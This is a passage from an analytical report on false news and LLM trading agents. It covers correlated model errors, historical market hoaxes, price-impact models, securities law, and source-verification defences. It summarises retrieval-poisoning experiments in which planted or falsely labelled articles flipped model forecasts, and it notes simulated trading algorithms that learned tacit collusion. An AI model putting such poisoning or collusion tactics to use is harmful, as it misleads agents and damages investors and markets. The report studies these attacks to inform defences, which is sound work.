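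The broadest evidence on shared mistakes comes from exam questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

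Random choice is a weak baseline because almost anyone would find some wrong answers more tempting than others. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and co-authors (2025) found the same pattern among capable models using another measure. If the pattern also holds for false news, agents built on more accurate models would err less often, but a story that fooled one of them would be more likely to fool the rest.

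A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to trading, because the models had to read and judge documents. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. At that correlation, a thousand agents would count as about 1.5 independent ones. But some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a person misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

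They then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the employers' preferences were random and unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were presumably a bad match for the job, so the models' agreement was partly correct.

Economists and computer scientists call the widespread use of one algorithm a monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) uses a model of hiring to show how a monoculture can arise and do harm without any attack. Each firm gains by switching to a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgement, but the firms as a group can end up with worse employees than if each had kept its own method. The owners of trading agents face a similar choice.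 Picking the highest-rated assistant is reasonable for each owner, but it makes the agents more alike.

### Evidence from real portfolios

The Swedish news site Dagens PS, citing Bloomberg, wrote that a New York University study of nearly a million institutional positions had confirmed that portfolios are becoming more alike, especially at firms that rely heavily on AI. The study appears to be Meng and Chen's *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), which also contains the article's claim that profitable trading signals now lose half their value in 18 months.

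The press account overstates the evidence. Meng and Chen report 99.5 million holdings but use them only to calibrate a simulation. In the simulation, the average similarity between two portfolios rises by 42%, from 0.21 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no holdings in common and 1 means identical proportions. The increase is larger among AI-using firms (58%) than among others (19%), but these figures are also simulated.

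*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, measured similarity in the filings themselves. It compared managers with at least $500 million before and after late 2016, when the first wave of deep learning reached asset management. Average similarity rose from 0.089 to 0.100, or about 12%, and the overlap in managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%. Similarity in the simulation starts at more than twice the real level and grows much faster, so the 42% deserves little weight.

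AI may not have caused even the 12% increase. Index investing grew over the same years, and a few technology companies came to make up much more of the American market. Meng and Chen try to isolate AI's effect by predicting each manager's adoption of AI partly from the manager's holdings in the 50 most popular stocks in 2013–2015. But managers who favour popular stocks would tend to resemble one another even without AI. The researchers adjust for index investing and for holdings in very large companies, which helps but probably doesn't remove the problem. The comparison also ends in 2022, before retail brokers offered the trading agents discussed here.

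A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) tested how language models pick stocks. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026), a version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings, mostly large technology companies, and kept 18% to 20% of the portfolio in Nvidia. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern. The chosen companies received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm.

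Models from four companies tend to choose the same kind of stock, apparently because those stocks get media attention. If customers follow these recommendations, many agents will own the same shares and could sell them at the same time. Fewer agents are likely to own shares in a small pump maker, though a false story about it would face less competition from genuine news.

### Reasons for agents to differ

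The best evidence that AI traders don't all behave alike comes from hedge funds. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that the returns of AI-driven funds moved together less than those of other funds. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) gives the average correlation between two AI-driven funds as 0.021, compared with 0.124 between two other funds with the same type of strategy. If these were correlations between forecasting errors, a thousand AI-driven funds would be equivalent to about 45 independent funds, and a thousand other funds to about eight.

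This result is uncertain. The abstract of another version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, probably an earlier one, reports the opposite, that AI funds move together more than other funds. The conclusion seems to depend on choices the researchers changed between versions. The sample is also small, since AI-driven funds made up about 2.7% of the hedge funds in 2023. Most of them trade across many markets with their own quantitative methods, so they have little in common with a retail customer's assistant that reads headlines. A low correlation in ordinary months also doesn't rule out a shared reaction to one dramatic story.

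Retail agents can respond differently to the same claim for several reasons. Some owners hold the pump maker's shares and others don't. One customer may want an agent to trade on the day's news, while another has told it to rebalance once a month. Some agents have cautious settings, which can stop them from opening a position that other agents would open. Two agents that check the news on different days could also respond differently, since Wang and Saxena's agent planned to do nothing about Amazon and Tesla on one test date and to buy both on another.

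Private information would also help. A professional fund that buys data on the pump maker's shipments could see that the company's main product is still leaving the factory. In Morris and Shin's terms, the fund has a high β, so it gives the public report less weight. Few small customers are likely to have such data.

Traders may also have a financial reason to differ from one another. Kim and colleagues describe work by Raghavan (2024) on a game in which players gain from being both accurate and different from their rivals. In that game, a less accurate model can be the better choice if competitors don't use it. Meng and Chen argue that imitation prevails in practice, because the best data are available to everyone, managers risk their careers by straying from accepted methods, and rivals quickly copy anything new. Both arguments apply better to professional firms than to retail customers,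 who may simply connect the assistant they already use.

Differences in settings and holdings reduce the number of agents that trade on a false story, but the rest still act together. Suppose half of the thousand agents on the shared feed would never trade on such a story. The false report would then produce about 375 wrong trades instead of 750, still all on the same 15% of stories. Those trades would be spread out only if the agents read different news.

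### The correlation that nobody seems to have measured

No one appears to have published a measurement of the correlation among trading agents that customers actually use. Brokers can see which agent accounts place similar orders within the same few minutes, but they may not know what an outside agent read beforehand. It is also unclear how many customers choose each model, news source and set of instructions, so the correlation can't be estimated from those choices.

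Wang and Saxena gave the same false items to four models, and Zhang and Stadie gave the same false articles to as many as five. Comparing these existing results item by item would show whether the models tend to fail on the same items, without new experiments. It would reveal little about shared sources, however, because the researchers supplied the news themselves.

To study the role of news sources, a researcher could connect several commercial assistants to practice accounts, leave their news tools at the default settings, and record what each one reads and trades over a few months. Genuine news would be enough. If the assistants usually read the same article within the same hour and place the same trade, a false article that reached one of them would probably reach and mislead the others.

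## What happens to prices when many act on one false report

No public case appears to show many language-model agents moving a price by trading on the same false story. But people and simpler programs have traded on false reports many times, and some of those cases are well documented.

### Six false reports

| Case | Origin | Price move | Correction and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, 8 September 2008 | Error: an old article resurfaced | Shares down as much as 76% | Denial after about 20 minutes; 11.2% down at the close; about seven days to recover |
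| Associated Press account, 23 April 2013 | Deliberate: hijacked Twitter account | About $136 billion off the S&P 500 in three minutes | Recovery within minutes |
| Vinci, 22 November 2016 | Deliberate: forged press release | Shares down 18.28% | First corrections after 8 minutes; almost 4% down at the close |
| Pentagon image, 22 May 2023 | Deliberate: fabricated picture, motive unknown | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | Recovery within minutes |
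| SEC account, 9 January 2024 | Deliberate: hijacked X account | Bitcoin up more than $1,000, then down more than $2,000 | Denial after about 15 minutes |
| Tariff pause, 7 April 2025 | Apparently an error | S&P 500 swung from a loss to a gain of more than 3% | White House denial within the hour; most of the gain lost |

The United case is the best documented, thanks to *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009). A 2002 article about the airline's bankruptcy reappeared on a Florida newspaper's website without a date showing it was from 2002, and Google's news crawler collected it. On the morning of 8 September 2008, an employee of a research firm found the article while looking for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminal service at about 10:53. The firm insisted that Google's copy carried that day's date, according to LAist.

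United's shares began to fall sharply from $11.85 at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00. The price had recovered to about $8 by the time Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, so buyers had reversed more than half of the fall before Bloomberg reported United's denial at 11:16. Some buyers may have noticed that the article gave United's share price as 97 cents.

The rest of the recovery was much slower. Carvalho and colleagues used movements in the S&P 500, airline shares and oil to estimate where the price would have been without the story. The actual price did not return to that estimate until the seventh day. They tested several explanations, including poor liquidity (difficulty in trading without moving the price) and the financial crisis of that month, but none fitted the data, so Carvalho and Klagge (2011) left the slow recovery unexplained.

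The story also hurt four other American airlines, whose shares fell by 26% to 32% at worst and closed 2.5% to 5.3% lower. Wang and Saxena's agent mostly ignored false stories about other companies, so many similar agents might do less harm to a company's rivals, at least until the rivals' prices started to fall.

At 16:06, two journalists on Bloomberg's Paris desk reported the contents of a forged press release about Vinci, the French construction company. Bloomberg deleted the dispatches and published five corrections between 16:14 and 16:16, according to the *Décision de la commission des sanctions du 11 décembre 2019* (2020) of the AMF, France's market regulator. Vinci's denial did not appear until 17:02. The shares recovered quickly but closed nearly 4% lower (AMF, 2017).

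Two of the six reports were false when they appeared but soon came true. The hijackers of the SEC's account announced that the agency, which regulates American securities, had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, and it did approve them the next day. President Trump paused most of his new tariffs two days after the false headline about a pause. Traders had good reason to find both reports plausible, and a model that rates stories by plausibility would have accepted them too.

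It is hard to say how much algorithms contributed to any of these moves. Software helped revive the United article, but a person forwarded it to traders. Many commentators blamed headline-reading programs for the 2013 fall, and its speed makes that likely, but Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many such programs took part. There seems to be no public figure for Vinci either.

### Cases since trading agents arrived

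On 23 February 2026 the Dow Jones index fell by 800 points. *A Substack Post Spooked Wall Street. That Should Worry All of Us* (The Daily Perspective, 2026) attributed part of the fall to an essay by Citrini Research. The essay was openly speculative, not a lie or a mistake, and took the form of a memo from June 2028 describing mass white-collar unemployment and a collapse in share prices. Attributing a day's fall to one essay involves a good deal of guesswork.

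Prediction markets have a weakness of their own because they rely on a source to determine who has won each contract. In November 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the Institute for the Study of War's online map of the fighting in Ukraine. Polymarket used the map to settle bets on which towns Russia would capture, including a town affected by the change. The institute later removed the change. An attacker who can alter such a source can change who gets paid without misleading any forecaster.

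Neither case shows a language-model agent trading on a false report. Brokers and trading firms may have seen such incidents without publishing them.

### How orders move a price

Economists often describe the effect of orders on a price with a rule from a 1985 model by Albert Kyle. A market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, sees only the net number of shares that everyone else wants to buy, Q. Part of Q comes from a trader who knows what the share is really worth, and the rest comes from people trading for unrelated reasons. The market maker can't tell them apart, so it changes the price in proportion to the total:

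Δp = λQ

Here Δp is the change in price, and Q is negative when people are selling. In Kyle's model, the size of λ is:

λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ)

The numerator, σᵥ, measures how uncertain the market maker is about the share's value, and σᵤ measures the usual size of the uninformed orders. The formula gives the only value of λ that meets two conditions. The first is that the informed trader maximizes profit. If the share is worth v and its price is p₀, the trader earns x(v − p₀ − λx) from buying x shares, which is greatest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The second is that the market maker must choose λ so that the new price is the best estimate of v, given the orders it sees.

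A sale of a given size therefore moves the price further when little is known about a company and few people trade its shares, as with the pump maker. Under the same rule, a false story can move the price even if the market maker has never read it, because the market maker treats the agents' sales as a sign that somebody may know something. In fact, the sales contain no real information about the company.

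The agents' likely effect on the price depends on the size of their orders compared with normal trading. In Wang and Saxena's backtest, each agent placed orders of about $16,000, so 10,000 such agents would place about $160 million of orders on the same side. The table compares this total with the daily turnover of a large stock ($20 billion) and a small one ($4 million). It assumes, for illustration, that one-sided orders worth 1% of a day's turnover move the price by 0.2%.

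| One-sided orders | Large stock | Small stock |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million (10,000 agents at $16,000) | 0.8% of daily turnover; price moves 0.16% | 40 days' turnover; the rule breaks down |
| $29 million (10,000 agents at $2,900) | 0.15% of daily turnover; price moves 0.03% | 7 days' turnover; the rule breaks down |
| $800,000 (280 agents at $2,900) | 0.004% of daily turnover; no visible effect | 20% of daily turnover; price moves 4% |

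The $2,900 and $800,000 figures are the earlier estimates based on Robinhood's agent accounts. The top row is unrealistic for sales of the small stock. A company with so little trading might be worth a few hundred million dollars, and agents that cannot sell short can sell only the shares they own. Purchases have no such limit, and Wang and Saxena's agent responded more often to good news than to bad. In a small stock, a false story about a takeover bid could therefore produce larger orders than a false story about a halted product.

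The speed of selling also affects the price. *Can misinformation be tolerated?* (Herzing and Muck, 2026) separates a temporary price impact, which depends on how fast people trade, from a permanent one, which depends on how much they trade in total. The large stock trades about $256 million in an average five minutes, so $160 million of sales in that time would be more than 60% of normal trading. Such a burst could push the price down by well over the 0.16% in the table, but much of that fall would disappear once the burst ended.

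Wang and Saxena estimate that an agent's $16,000 order in a thinly traded stock would cost it $5 to $20 by moving the price. For N agents they multiply N by about $10, and add that the total rises faster than N if the orders arrive within seconds of each other. Under Kyle's rule this extra cost soon becomes the main one, because each agent pays for the price move that all the agents cause. A cost of $10 on $16,000 is a price move of about 0.06%, so a thousand such orders at once would move the price by about 60% and cost around $10 million in total instead of $10,000. The 60% shouldn't be taken literally, since measured price impact usually grows more slowly than order size, but the calculation shows why results for one agent can't be multiplied by the number of agents.

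### When the price seems to confirm the story

A falling price is weak evidence for a story if the sellers all read the same report. Suppose an agent gives the report about the pump maker a 30% chance of being true and then sees the shares fall by 5%. If it assumes that such a fall is four times as likely when the report is true as when it is false, its estimate should rise to 63%. But if the shares fell because other agents had read the same report, they would have fallen whether or not it was true, and the estimate should stay at 30%. An agent that sees only prices and headlines has no easy way to distinguish the two cases.

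People make the same mistake. In April 2025, the television channel CNBC aired the false tariff headline, and later explained that it had shown unconfirmed information while chasing news of the market's moves. The price moves caused by the headline had helped to spread it.

Trend followers would add to the fall without reading the story at all. If every 1% fall leads them to sell enough to push the price down by another fraction g of 1%, the total fall is:

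initial fall / (1 − g)

With an initial fall of 4%, the total fall is 8% if g is 0.5 and 20% if g is 0.8. If g reaches 1, the fall has no limit in this simple formula, but in a real market it continues only until enough buyers appear. Automatic orders to sell below a certain price have the same effect as trend followers.

Language-model traders may have a high g. According to *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), they tend to expect recent price trends to continue, as human investors do. They also traded closely in line with their stated expectations, which people often fail to do. This evidence comes from simulated markets, and it is unclear whether the results hold where people and AI systems trade together.

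Market makers can worsen the fall by withdrawing. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a threshold beyond which liquidity collapses. Under some conditions in the model, a market that has collapsed stays illiquid, even though one that has not collapsed would keep working. A short burst of selling by misled agents could then leave the market illiquid after the selling stops. The formulas have been checked only in simulations.

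### Traders who know better

A trader who knows that the story is false can profit by buying from the misled agents. Suppose the agents sell Q shares and this trader buys x of them. Under Kyle's rule, the price ends up λ(Q − x) below the share's real value, and the trader gains λ(Q − x)x. The gain is greatest when x is half of Q, so a single well-informed trader halves the fall. If n such traders compete, the remaining fall is:

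λQ / (n + 1)

Four informed traders would reduce the effect on the price to a fifth of its size, and nine would reduce it to a tenth. In the small stock, nine would shrink the 4% fall to 0.4%.

This calculation assumes that the traders have enough money and are certain that the story is false. Traders who bought United shares at $3 could not have been certain, since the company really had gone bankrupt six years earlier. A quick, authoritative denial removes most of that doubt and gives slower agents a reason to stop selling.

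The opposing traders are therefore likely to win when a stock is heavily traded and someone with authority can refute the story within minutes. The false reports about the White House and the Pentagon met both conditions, because reporters could see the buildings and thousands of professional traders were watching the index. A small company is a much easier target, especially in the evening, because few professionals follow it, its press officer may have gone home, and a claim about a regulator's private decision may take a day to disprove.

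Even well-informed traders don't always push a wrong price back towards the shares' real value. In a 1990 model by De Long and colleagues, reviewed in *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008), speculators who receive good news buy more than the news justifies, because they expect trend followers to buy later at a higher price. A trader who knew that the pump maker story was false might likewise sell first, wait for trend followers to drive the price down further, and buy the shares back near the bottom.

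Recent experiments suggest that trading algorithms can learn by themselves to push a price beyond what real news justifies and then sell together, at the expense of trend followers. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein 2026), the algorithms learn by trial and error, keeping a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation. Versions that could also plan ahead learned this strategy without communicating. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) reports that the algorithms settle on it when trend following is strong, which is also when a false story would do the most damage.

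The traders best placed to recognise a false story may correct the price more slowly if they behave like the algorithms in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). Those algorithms earned high profits by trading less aggressively on their information. When random trading was light, each algorithm held back because it had learned that the others would punish aggressive trades. When random trading was heavy, the algorithms had learned from a few bad results to avoid aggressive strategies altogether. Prices became less informative in both cases.

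Goldstein argues that laboratory results carry over to real markets unusually well for algorithms, because an algorithm cannot detect that it is in a laboratory. But the simulated market also has to resemble a real one, which has many competitors and changing rules. These algorithms are not language models and do not read news, so the experiments provide little evidence about who would believe a false story and are more useful as a warning about who might exploit one.

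### Models of markets with false news

*Fake News and Asset Price Dynamics* (Mignot, Pellizzari and Westerhoff, 2024) adds persistent false news to a well-known market model by William Brock and Cars Hommes, in which traders switch between two ways of predicting a price. Fundamentalists expect the price to return to the value that the company's dividends justify. Chartists expect the latest price trend to continue. Traders tend to move to whichever method has recently done better, after allowing for its cost.

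The price at which this market can settle is:

P = [D + F − a(σ_d² + σ_f²)S] / r

D is the average dividend, F is the average error that false news causes in people's estimates of the dividend, and r is the interest rate. The two σ² terms measure the uncertainty caused by real dividend changes and by false news. The discount that traders demand for holding a risky share is found by multiplying these terms by a, the traders' dislike of risk, and S, the number of shares per trader.

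False news lowers the price even if the good and bad lies cancel out, so that F is zero. Suppose the dividend is $5, the interest rate is 5% and the risk discount is $1. The price is ($5 − $1)/0.05, or $80. If false news raises the discount to $1.50, the price falls to $70, although nobody expects a lower average dividend.

False news also makes it more expensive to work out what a company is worth, so more traders become chartists. The market is stable only while the share of chartists, multiplied by the strength of their trend following, is below 1 + r, where r is the interest rate. If chartists expect a $1 rise to lead to another $1.50 rise and the interest rate is 5%, the market becomes unstable once they make up more than 70% of traders. Mignot and colleagues find that prices can shift suddenly from calm to wild swings. The model describes the slow effect of persistent false news better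 than the effect of a single story that someone denies within ten minutes.

Herzing and Muck model a much shorter episode. One trader has to buy or sell a large holding by a deadline, and others who hear about it try to profit by trading ahead. Some of them receive false information about the size of the holding, and everyone is certain their own information is correct.

In this model, an error below a certain size causes no extra price movement. That threshold is higher when the stock is liquid and lower when more traders are pursuing the victim. The effect of the false information also fades over time. Contradictory errors can cancel out, so traders may be misinformed even when the price is calm. The false information in the model is about another trader's position, not the company, so the thresholds don't apply directly to a story like the pump maker's. But the lower threshold for larger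 groups fits the concern about many agents reading the same feed.

### Fraudulent articles about real companies

The best evidence on ordinary false articles comes from Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, who used an undercover SEC investigation into writers who had published paid promotional articles on investment websites while posing as independent analysts. According to a summary by Mignot and colleagues, such articles affected prices, volatility and trading volume. After the SEC exposed the scheme, small investors also traded less on honest articles from the same websites.

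Unlike most of the hoaxes in the table, these articles were meant to persuade readers to buy shares, often in a small company. Nobody issued a denial within minutes because few people knew that the articles were fraudulent. A campaign against trading agents could take the same form, and it might do more lasting damage than a dramatic headline because each article would give other traders little reason to check it.

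### Who can profit

An attacker who bet on a fall in the pump maker's shares before publishing the false story would gain little at present. In the small stock, 280 misled agents moved the price by 4%, so a $100,000 short position could make at most $4,000, and the attacker's own orders would reduce that profit. A larger position would earn more, but it would also move the price further against the attacker and attract more attention.

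Past hoaxers have found it hard to profit from the price moves they caused. The SEC accused a Scottish trader, James Craig, of imitating two research firms on Twitter in 2013 and posting false claims about two small companies. One company's shares fell by 28% and the other's by 16%, but his attempts to profit largely failed. Fast traders who had no part in a hoax can profit by recognising it and buying at the bottom.

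A false story can also benefit someone who never trades the shares. Wang and Saxena point out that orders close to the end of the day can distort the closing price, which is used to value funds' holdings and to settle some derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset). A rival company or a hostile government may want only to cause damage, so the difficulty of taking a profit would not deter it.

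### How the law treats someone who only publishes

In the United States, the main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements of important facts made "in connection with" the purchase or sale of a security. Courts have applied the phrase to public statements that would reasonably lead investors to buy or sell, and the person who makes the statement doesn't have to trade. The authorities must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, so an honest mistake like the United article is not fraud. A separate ban on false statements, in section 9(a)(4) of the Securities Exchange Act, applies only to brokers, dealers and people who are themselves buying or selling.

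Prosecutors may also use laws unrelated to manipulation. An Alabama man who helped take over the SEC's account pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit identity theft and access-device fraud, and received a 14-month prison sentence in 2025. An attacker who publishes on their own website commits no such offence, so a case against them would have to depend much more on the false statement itself.

European Union law goes further. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation treats spreading false or misleading signals about a share as manipulation if the person knew, or should have known, that the information was false. Article 15 prohibits this even if the person neither trades nor profits. The EU's minimum criminal rules on spreading false information are narrower. They require intent and an advantage or profit for the publisher or someone else, though member states can set stricter rules.

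The civil rule can apply even to a publisher that was itself deceived, as it did in the Vinci case. The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019 for publishing information from the hoax that it ought to have known was false. An appeal court cut the fine to €3 million because Bloomberg had corrected the error quickly, according to Bloomberg News' *Bloomberg Fined $3.5 Million in French Appeal Over Hoax Release* (2021). France's highest civil court upheld the reduced fine in February 2024, in a ruling available in English from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Bloomberg was fined even though Article 21 of the regulation requires authorities to take press freedom and journalistic standards into account.

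Owners whose agents sell because of a false story are placing genuine orders and don't intend to mislead anyone. The main legal risk falls instead on the person who wrote the story and, in the EU, on careless outlets that repeat it. The writer may be hard to find. Within a day of the Vinci hoax, the AMF announced in *The consequences of the serious market dysfunction relative to the Vinci share* (2016) that it had begun looking into it, including who might have profited. Almost five years later, nobody had publicly identified the forger.

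## Source verification: checking who published a story and whether it is true

Regulators usually act after a false story has moved a price, so an agent has to check the story before it trades. With the report about the pump maker, the agent would need to know whether the trade newspaper published it, whether anyone has altered the text since, and whether the regulator stopped the shipments. Technical checks can answer the first two questions fairly well, but they can't show that the shipments stopped.

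Few designs make even the easier checks. Wang and Saxena cite their own earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, none of which both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets.

### Lists of approved publishers

The simplest check is a list of publishers whose stories the program may read. Lu and Zhang tried a list of the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive of 10,600. Without the list, five false articles changed 74% of "no" forecasts to "yes". With the list in use and the false articles coming from obscure sites, only 14% changed, about what random variation produces. The list did not reduce accuracy on clean news, where the forecaster's Brier score went from 0.250 to 0.248.

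The protection disappeared when the same articles carried the names of listed publishers, and 77% of the "no" forecasts changed. The program compared each article's publisher label with the list but did not check whether the label was genuine.

A list may exclude more useful news in other settings. Lu and Zhang's questions came from forecasting platforms, whose questions tend to be about events that large outlets cover. True news about a small pump maker may appear first in a trade newspaper that ranks well below the top 2,000, and the list would discard it. Their list also ranks publishers by how much they publish, so a busy content farm could qualify. A list based on reliability would need people to compile it and keep it current.

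Some false stories would get through even a careful list of approved sources. Zhang and Stadie did not test such a list, but they point out that their attacker could publish through paid press-release wires. An agent's owner would probably want to include those wires because companies announce real news there, but the fake Walmart release of 2021 also came through one.

### Verified domains

A program can avoid forged labels by identifying the publisher from the web address. When the program opens a secure page, the site presents a certificate showing that it controls that address. Ordinary web software already checks this, and certificates are cheap or free. A forger can write "Reuters" at the top of a page but can't serve the page from Reuters' address without breaking into Reuters' systems. A list of publishers' addresses would have stopped the forged labels in Lu and Zhang's test.

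Agents often read a copy of the page from a feed or search index. In that case, the crawler has to check the page's address and include it with the text, and the agent's owner has to trust the vendor to do this.

A certificate doesn't show that the people who control an address are honest. The imitation trade newspaper in the pump maker example would have its own address and a valid certificate. A list of approved addresses would exclude it, but approved addresses also carry material their owners never checked, such as readers' posts and automatically reprinted press releases.

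### Signed text and content credentials

A digital signature connects a publisher to an exact text. The publisher's software creates the signature from the text and a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. If someone changes a single figure in the story, the check fails. The signature can also cover the date, which could have helped in the United Airlines case, where traders mistook a 2002 article for current news.

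Digital signatures require work from everyone in the supply line. Publishers have to guard their keys and replace stolen ones, and feeds have to preserve the signatures. The trading agent has to check each signature before a model summarises the story, because the signature won't match the summary.

Wang and Saxena suggest that an agent could act only on claims that the organisation concerned has signed. They concede that nobody has the infrastructure for this yet, and that genuine early rumours would lack a signature too. A newspaper could sign its own report of fraud at the pump maker, but the company is unlikely to sign it, so an agent that insisted on the company's signature would miss the story. Wang and Saxena also note that a signature shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true.

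Content credentials apply the same idea to files, using an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A signed record attached to a picture, for example, can show which device or program made it and how it was later edited. The standard is best known for its use with images, audio and video, so it is less useful to agents that read text.

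A picture's credentials are easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy them and some websites remove them when they process the picture. Many genuine pictures never had any. The fabricated Pentagon image of 2023 would have had no credentials from a news agency's camera, but traders could have concluded little from their absence. Credentials also can't show whether the caption on a genuine picture is true.

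### The false bid for Avon

An official filing can be false even when it appears on a regulator's own website, as the fake bid for Avon in 2015 shows. Gandel (2015), in *Here's how much the Avon stock fraudster who infiltrated the SEC made*, described how a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners got a login to EDGAR, the SEC's filing system. The firm submitted a form stating that it was incorporated, along with a London mailing address and a notary's confirmation that it had allegedly faked.

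Shortly before noon on 14 May, PTG filed an offer to buy Avon for $18.75 a share. The shares had been trading at about $6.50. Primack reported in *SEC enables Avon stock scam, and doesn’t seem to care* (2015) that PTG needed only its own login to make the filing appear under Avon's name. Avon took about an hour and a half to issue a denial.

An SEC spokesman told Primack that EDGAR received about 4,000 filings a day and published them automatically. He called it "a repository for what is filed, not what is accurate". The false bid was still online the next day, and under the SEC's rules only the filer could ask to have it removed.

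A program that checked only the source would have found a genuine EDGAR filing. But the filing twice called the buyer, PTG, by the name of a real investment firm, TPG Capital, and gave false phone numbers and addresses for PTG's lawyers. A web search for PTG found nothing, which is odd for a firm that claims it can buy a large company.

Traders seem to have doubted the bid. The shares rose 20%, or about $1.30, but could have risen by as much as $12.25 if everyone had believed it. By that crude measure, traders gave the bid roughly one chance in nine. The exchange halted trading during the rise, so the price might otherwise have gone higher.

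An agent that accepted only Avon's own filings would have ignored the hoax, but it would also have ignored genuine takeover offers, because the bidder files those. Wang and Saxena give an EDGAR filing number as an example of proof an agent could require, but in 2015 that number showed only that someone with a login had submitted the document.

The SEC found its suspect by tracing the filing to an internet address in Bulgaria and comparing trades. Three weeks after the hoax, the SEC (2015) announced a freeze on two brokerage accounts and alleged that a Bulgarian trader, Nedko Nedev, had made about $5,000 in excess profits. According to Gandel, Nedev lost about $85,000 on his Avon position overall, so the hoax only reduced his loss.

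The SEC linked the same defendants to two earlier hoaxes. A false filing in 2012 raised Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory's shares by 4.6%, and a false press release in 2014 raised the insurer Tower Group's by 32%, according to Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid*. A hoax evidently didn't need an official filing to move a share price, since the press release moved its target's price the most.

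In March 2020 a court ordered Nedev, who had not contested the case, to pay a $470,000 penalty. The companies that owned the two accounts agreed to pay $1 million in penalties without admitting the allegations. By then, the SEC (2020) had dropped PTG from the case as a fictitious entity, which meant EDGAR had given a login to a company that did not exist.

Checking that an account is genuine does not catch false messages posted by someone who has hijacked it. This happened to the Associated Press's account in 2013 and the SEC's in 2024. A separate signature might have exposed the hijackings, because the hijackers would have needed the signing key as well as access to the account.

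The table applies a publisher list and a signature check to five false reports. Nobody ran these checks at the time, so the answers are inferences from how each report spread.

| False report | Would a list of approved publishers have stopped it? | Would a signature check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avon bid, 2015 | No, if the list included EDGAR | No, the fictitious bidder could have signed its own filing |
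| Associated Press account, 2013 | No, the account was genuine | Yes, unless the hijackers also had the signing key |
| Vinci press release, 2016 | No, once Bloomberg had reported it | Yes, if Bloomberg had required Vinci's signature |
| Walmart press release, 2021 | No, if the list included the wire | Yes, if readers had required Walmart's own signature |
| United Airlines article, 2008 | No, it came from a real newspaper | Only if the signature covered the date and readers checked it |

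### Publisher labels and sources named in the text

Wang and Saxena's trading agent responded to a named source, while Lu and Zhang's forecaster did not respond to the publisher's name. The two experiments changed different things, however. Lu and Zhang changed the label attached to each article, and their program then had a model condense the article into bullet points. The prompts they print don't make clear whether the bullet points kept the label, so the forecasting model may never have seen it.

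Their articles also cited sources in the text, regardless of the label. The false Tether article, for example, cites an official press release and a company spokesman. Wang and Saxena removed this kind of attribution, in their case a reference to federal investigators. Both results would make sense if models' responses depend on the sources named in a story and very little on who published it.

That would be a weakness in an agent, because anyone can write that investigators have confirmed something, while a program can check which website a story came from. Lu and Zhang conclude that rules about sources have to operate outside the model. This seems right whichever explanation is correct, because the model's assessment of a publisher no longer matters if ordinary software removes unapproved articles before the model reads them.

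### The limits of judging the text alone

A false news story contains no hidden instructions, so a filter would have to detect signs that the story was made up. Wang and Saxena argue that this can't work well, because a true report of an executive's arrest and a made-up one can have the same wording. A filter that checks only the text can't tell them apart, so it can block more false reports only by also blocking more true ones.

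How serious this problem is depends on how similar true and false reports are, which Wang and Saxena did not measure. They tested no such filter and did not compare their made-up stories with real breaking news. Their evidence shows only that the agent responds to wording that real reports also contain.

The recognition test described earlier gives a better idea. Models flagging passages at random would have flagged equal shares of false and genuine ones, so the gap between 98% and 46% means the text did contain useful clues. But language models had invented those false stories from scratch, and other kinds of false story may contain fewer clues.

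### Removing suspicious passages

Zhang and Stadie turned the recognition test into a filter. Before forecasting, the model checks each of the five retrieved passages and discards any it classifies as fabricated. This takes six model calls per forecast instead of one.

| Type of text | Share that the filter removed |
|---|---|
| Invented articles | 99.7% |
| Genuine articles with one altered fact | 35% |
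| Genuine passages | 34% |
| Genuine articles new to the forecaster | 47% |

The filter worked well against wholly invented stories. When the model's input included such a story, the filter reduced the reversal rate for opposing stock forecasts from 74% to 23%, close to the 20% rate when the search never finds the false article.

The filter also removed much of the real news. The model kept between two and three of four genuine passages on average, and in 5% of cases it had nothing left to read. The 47% figure is the most worrying for a trader, because if the regulator really had stopped the pump maker's shipments, an agent with this filter might be about as likely to discard the report as to read it.

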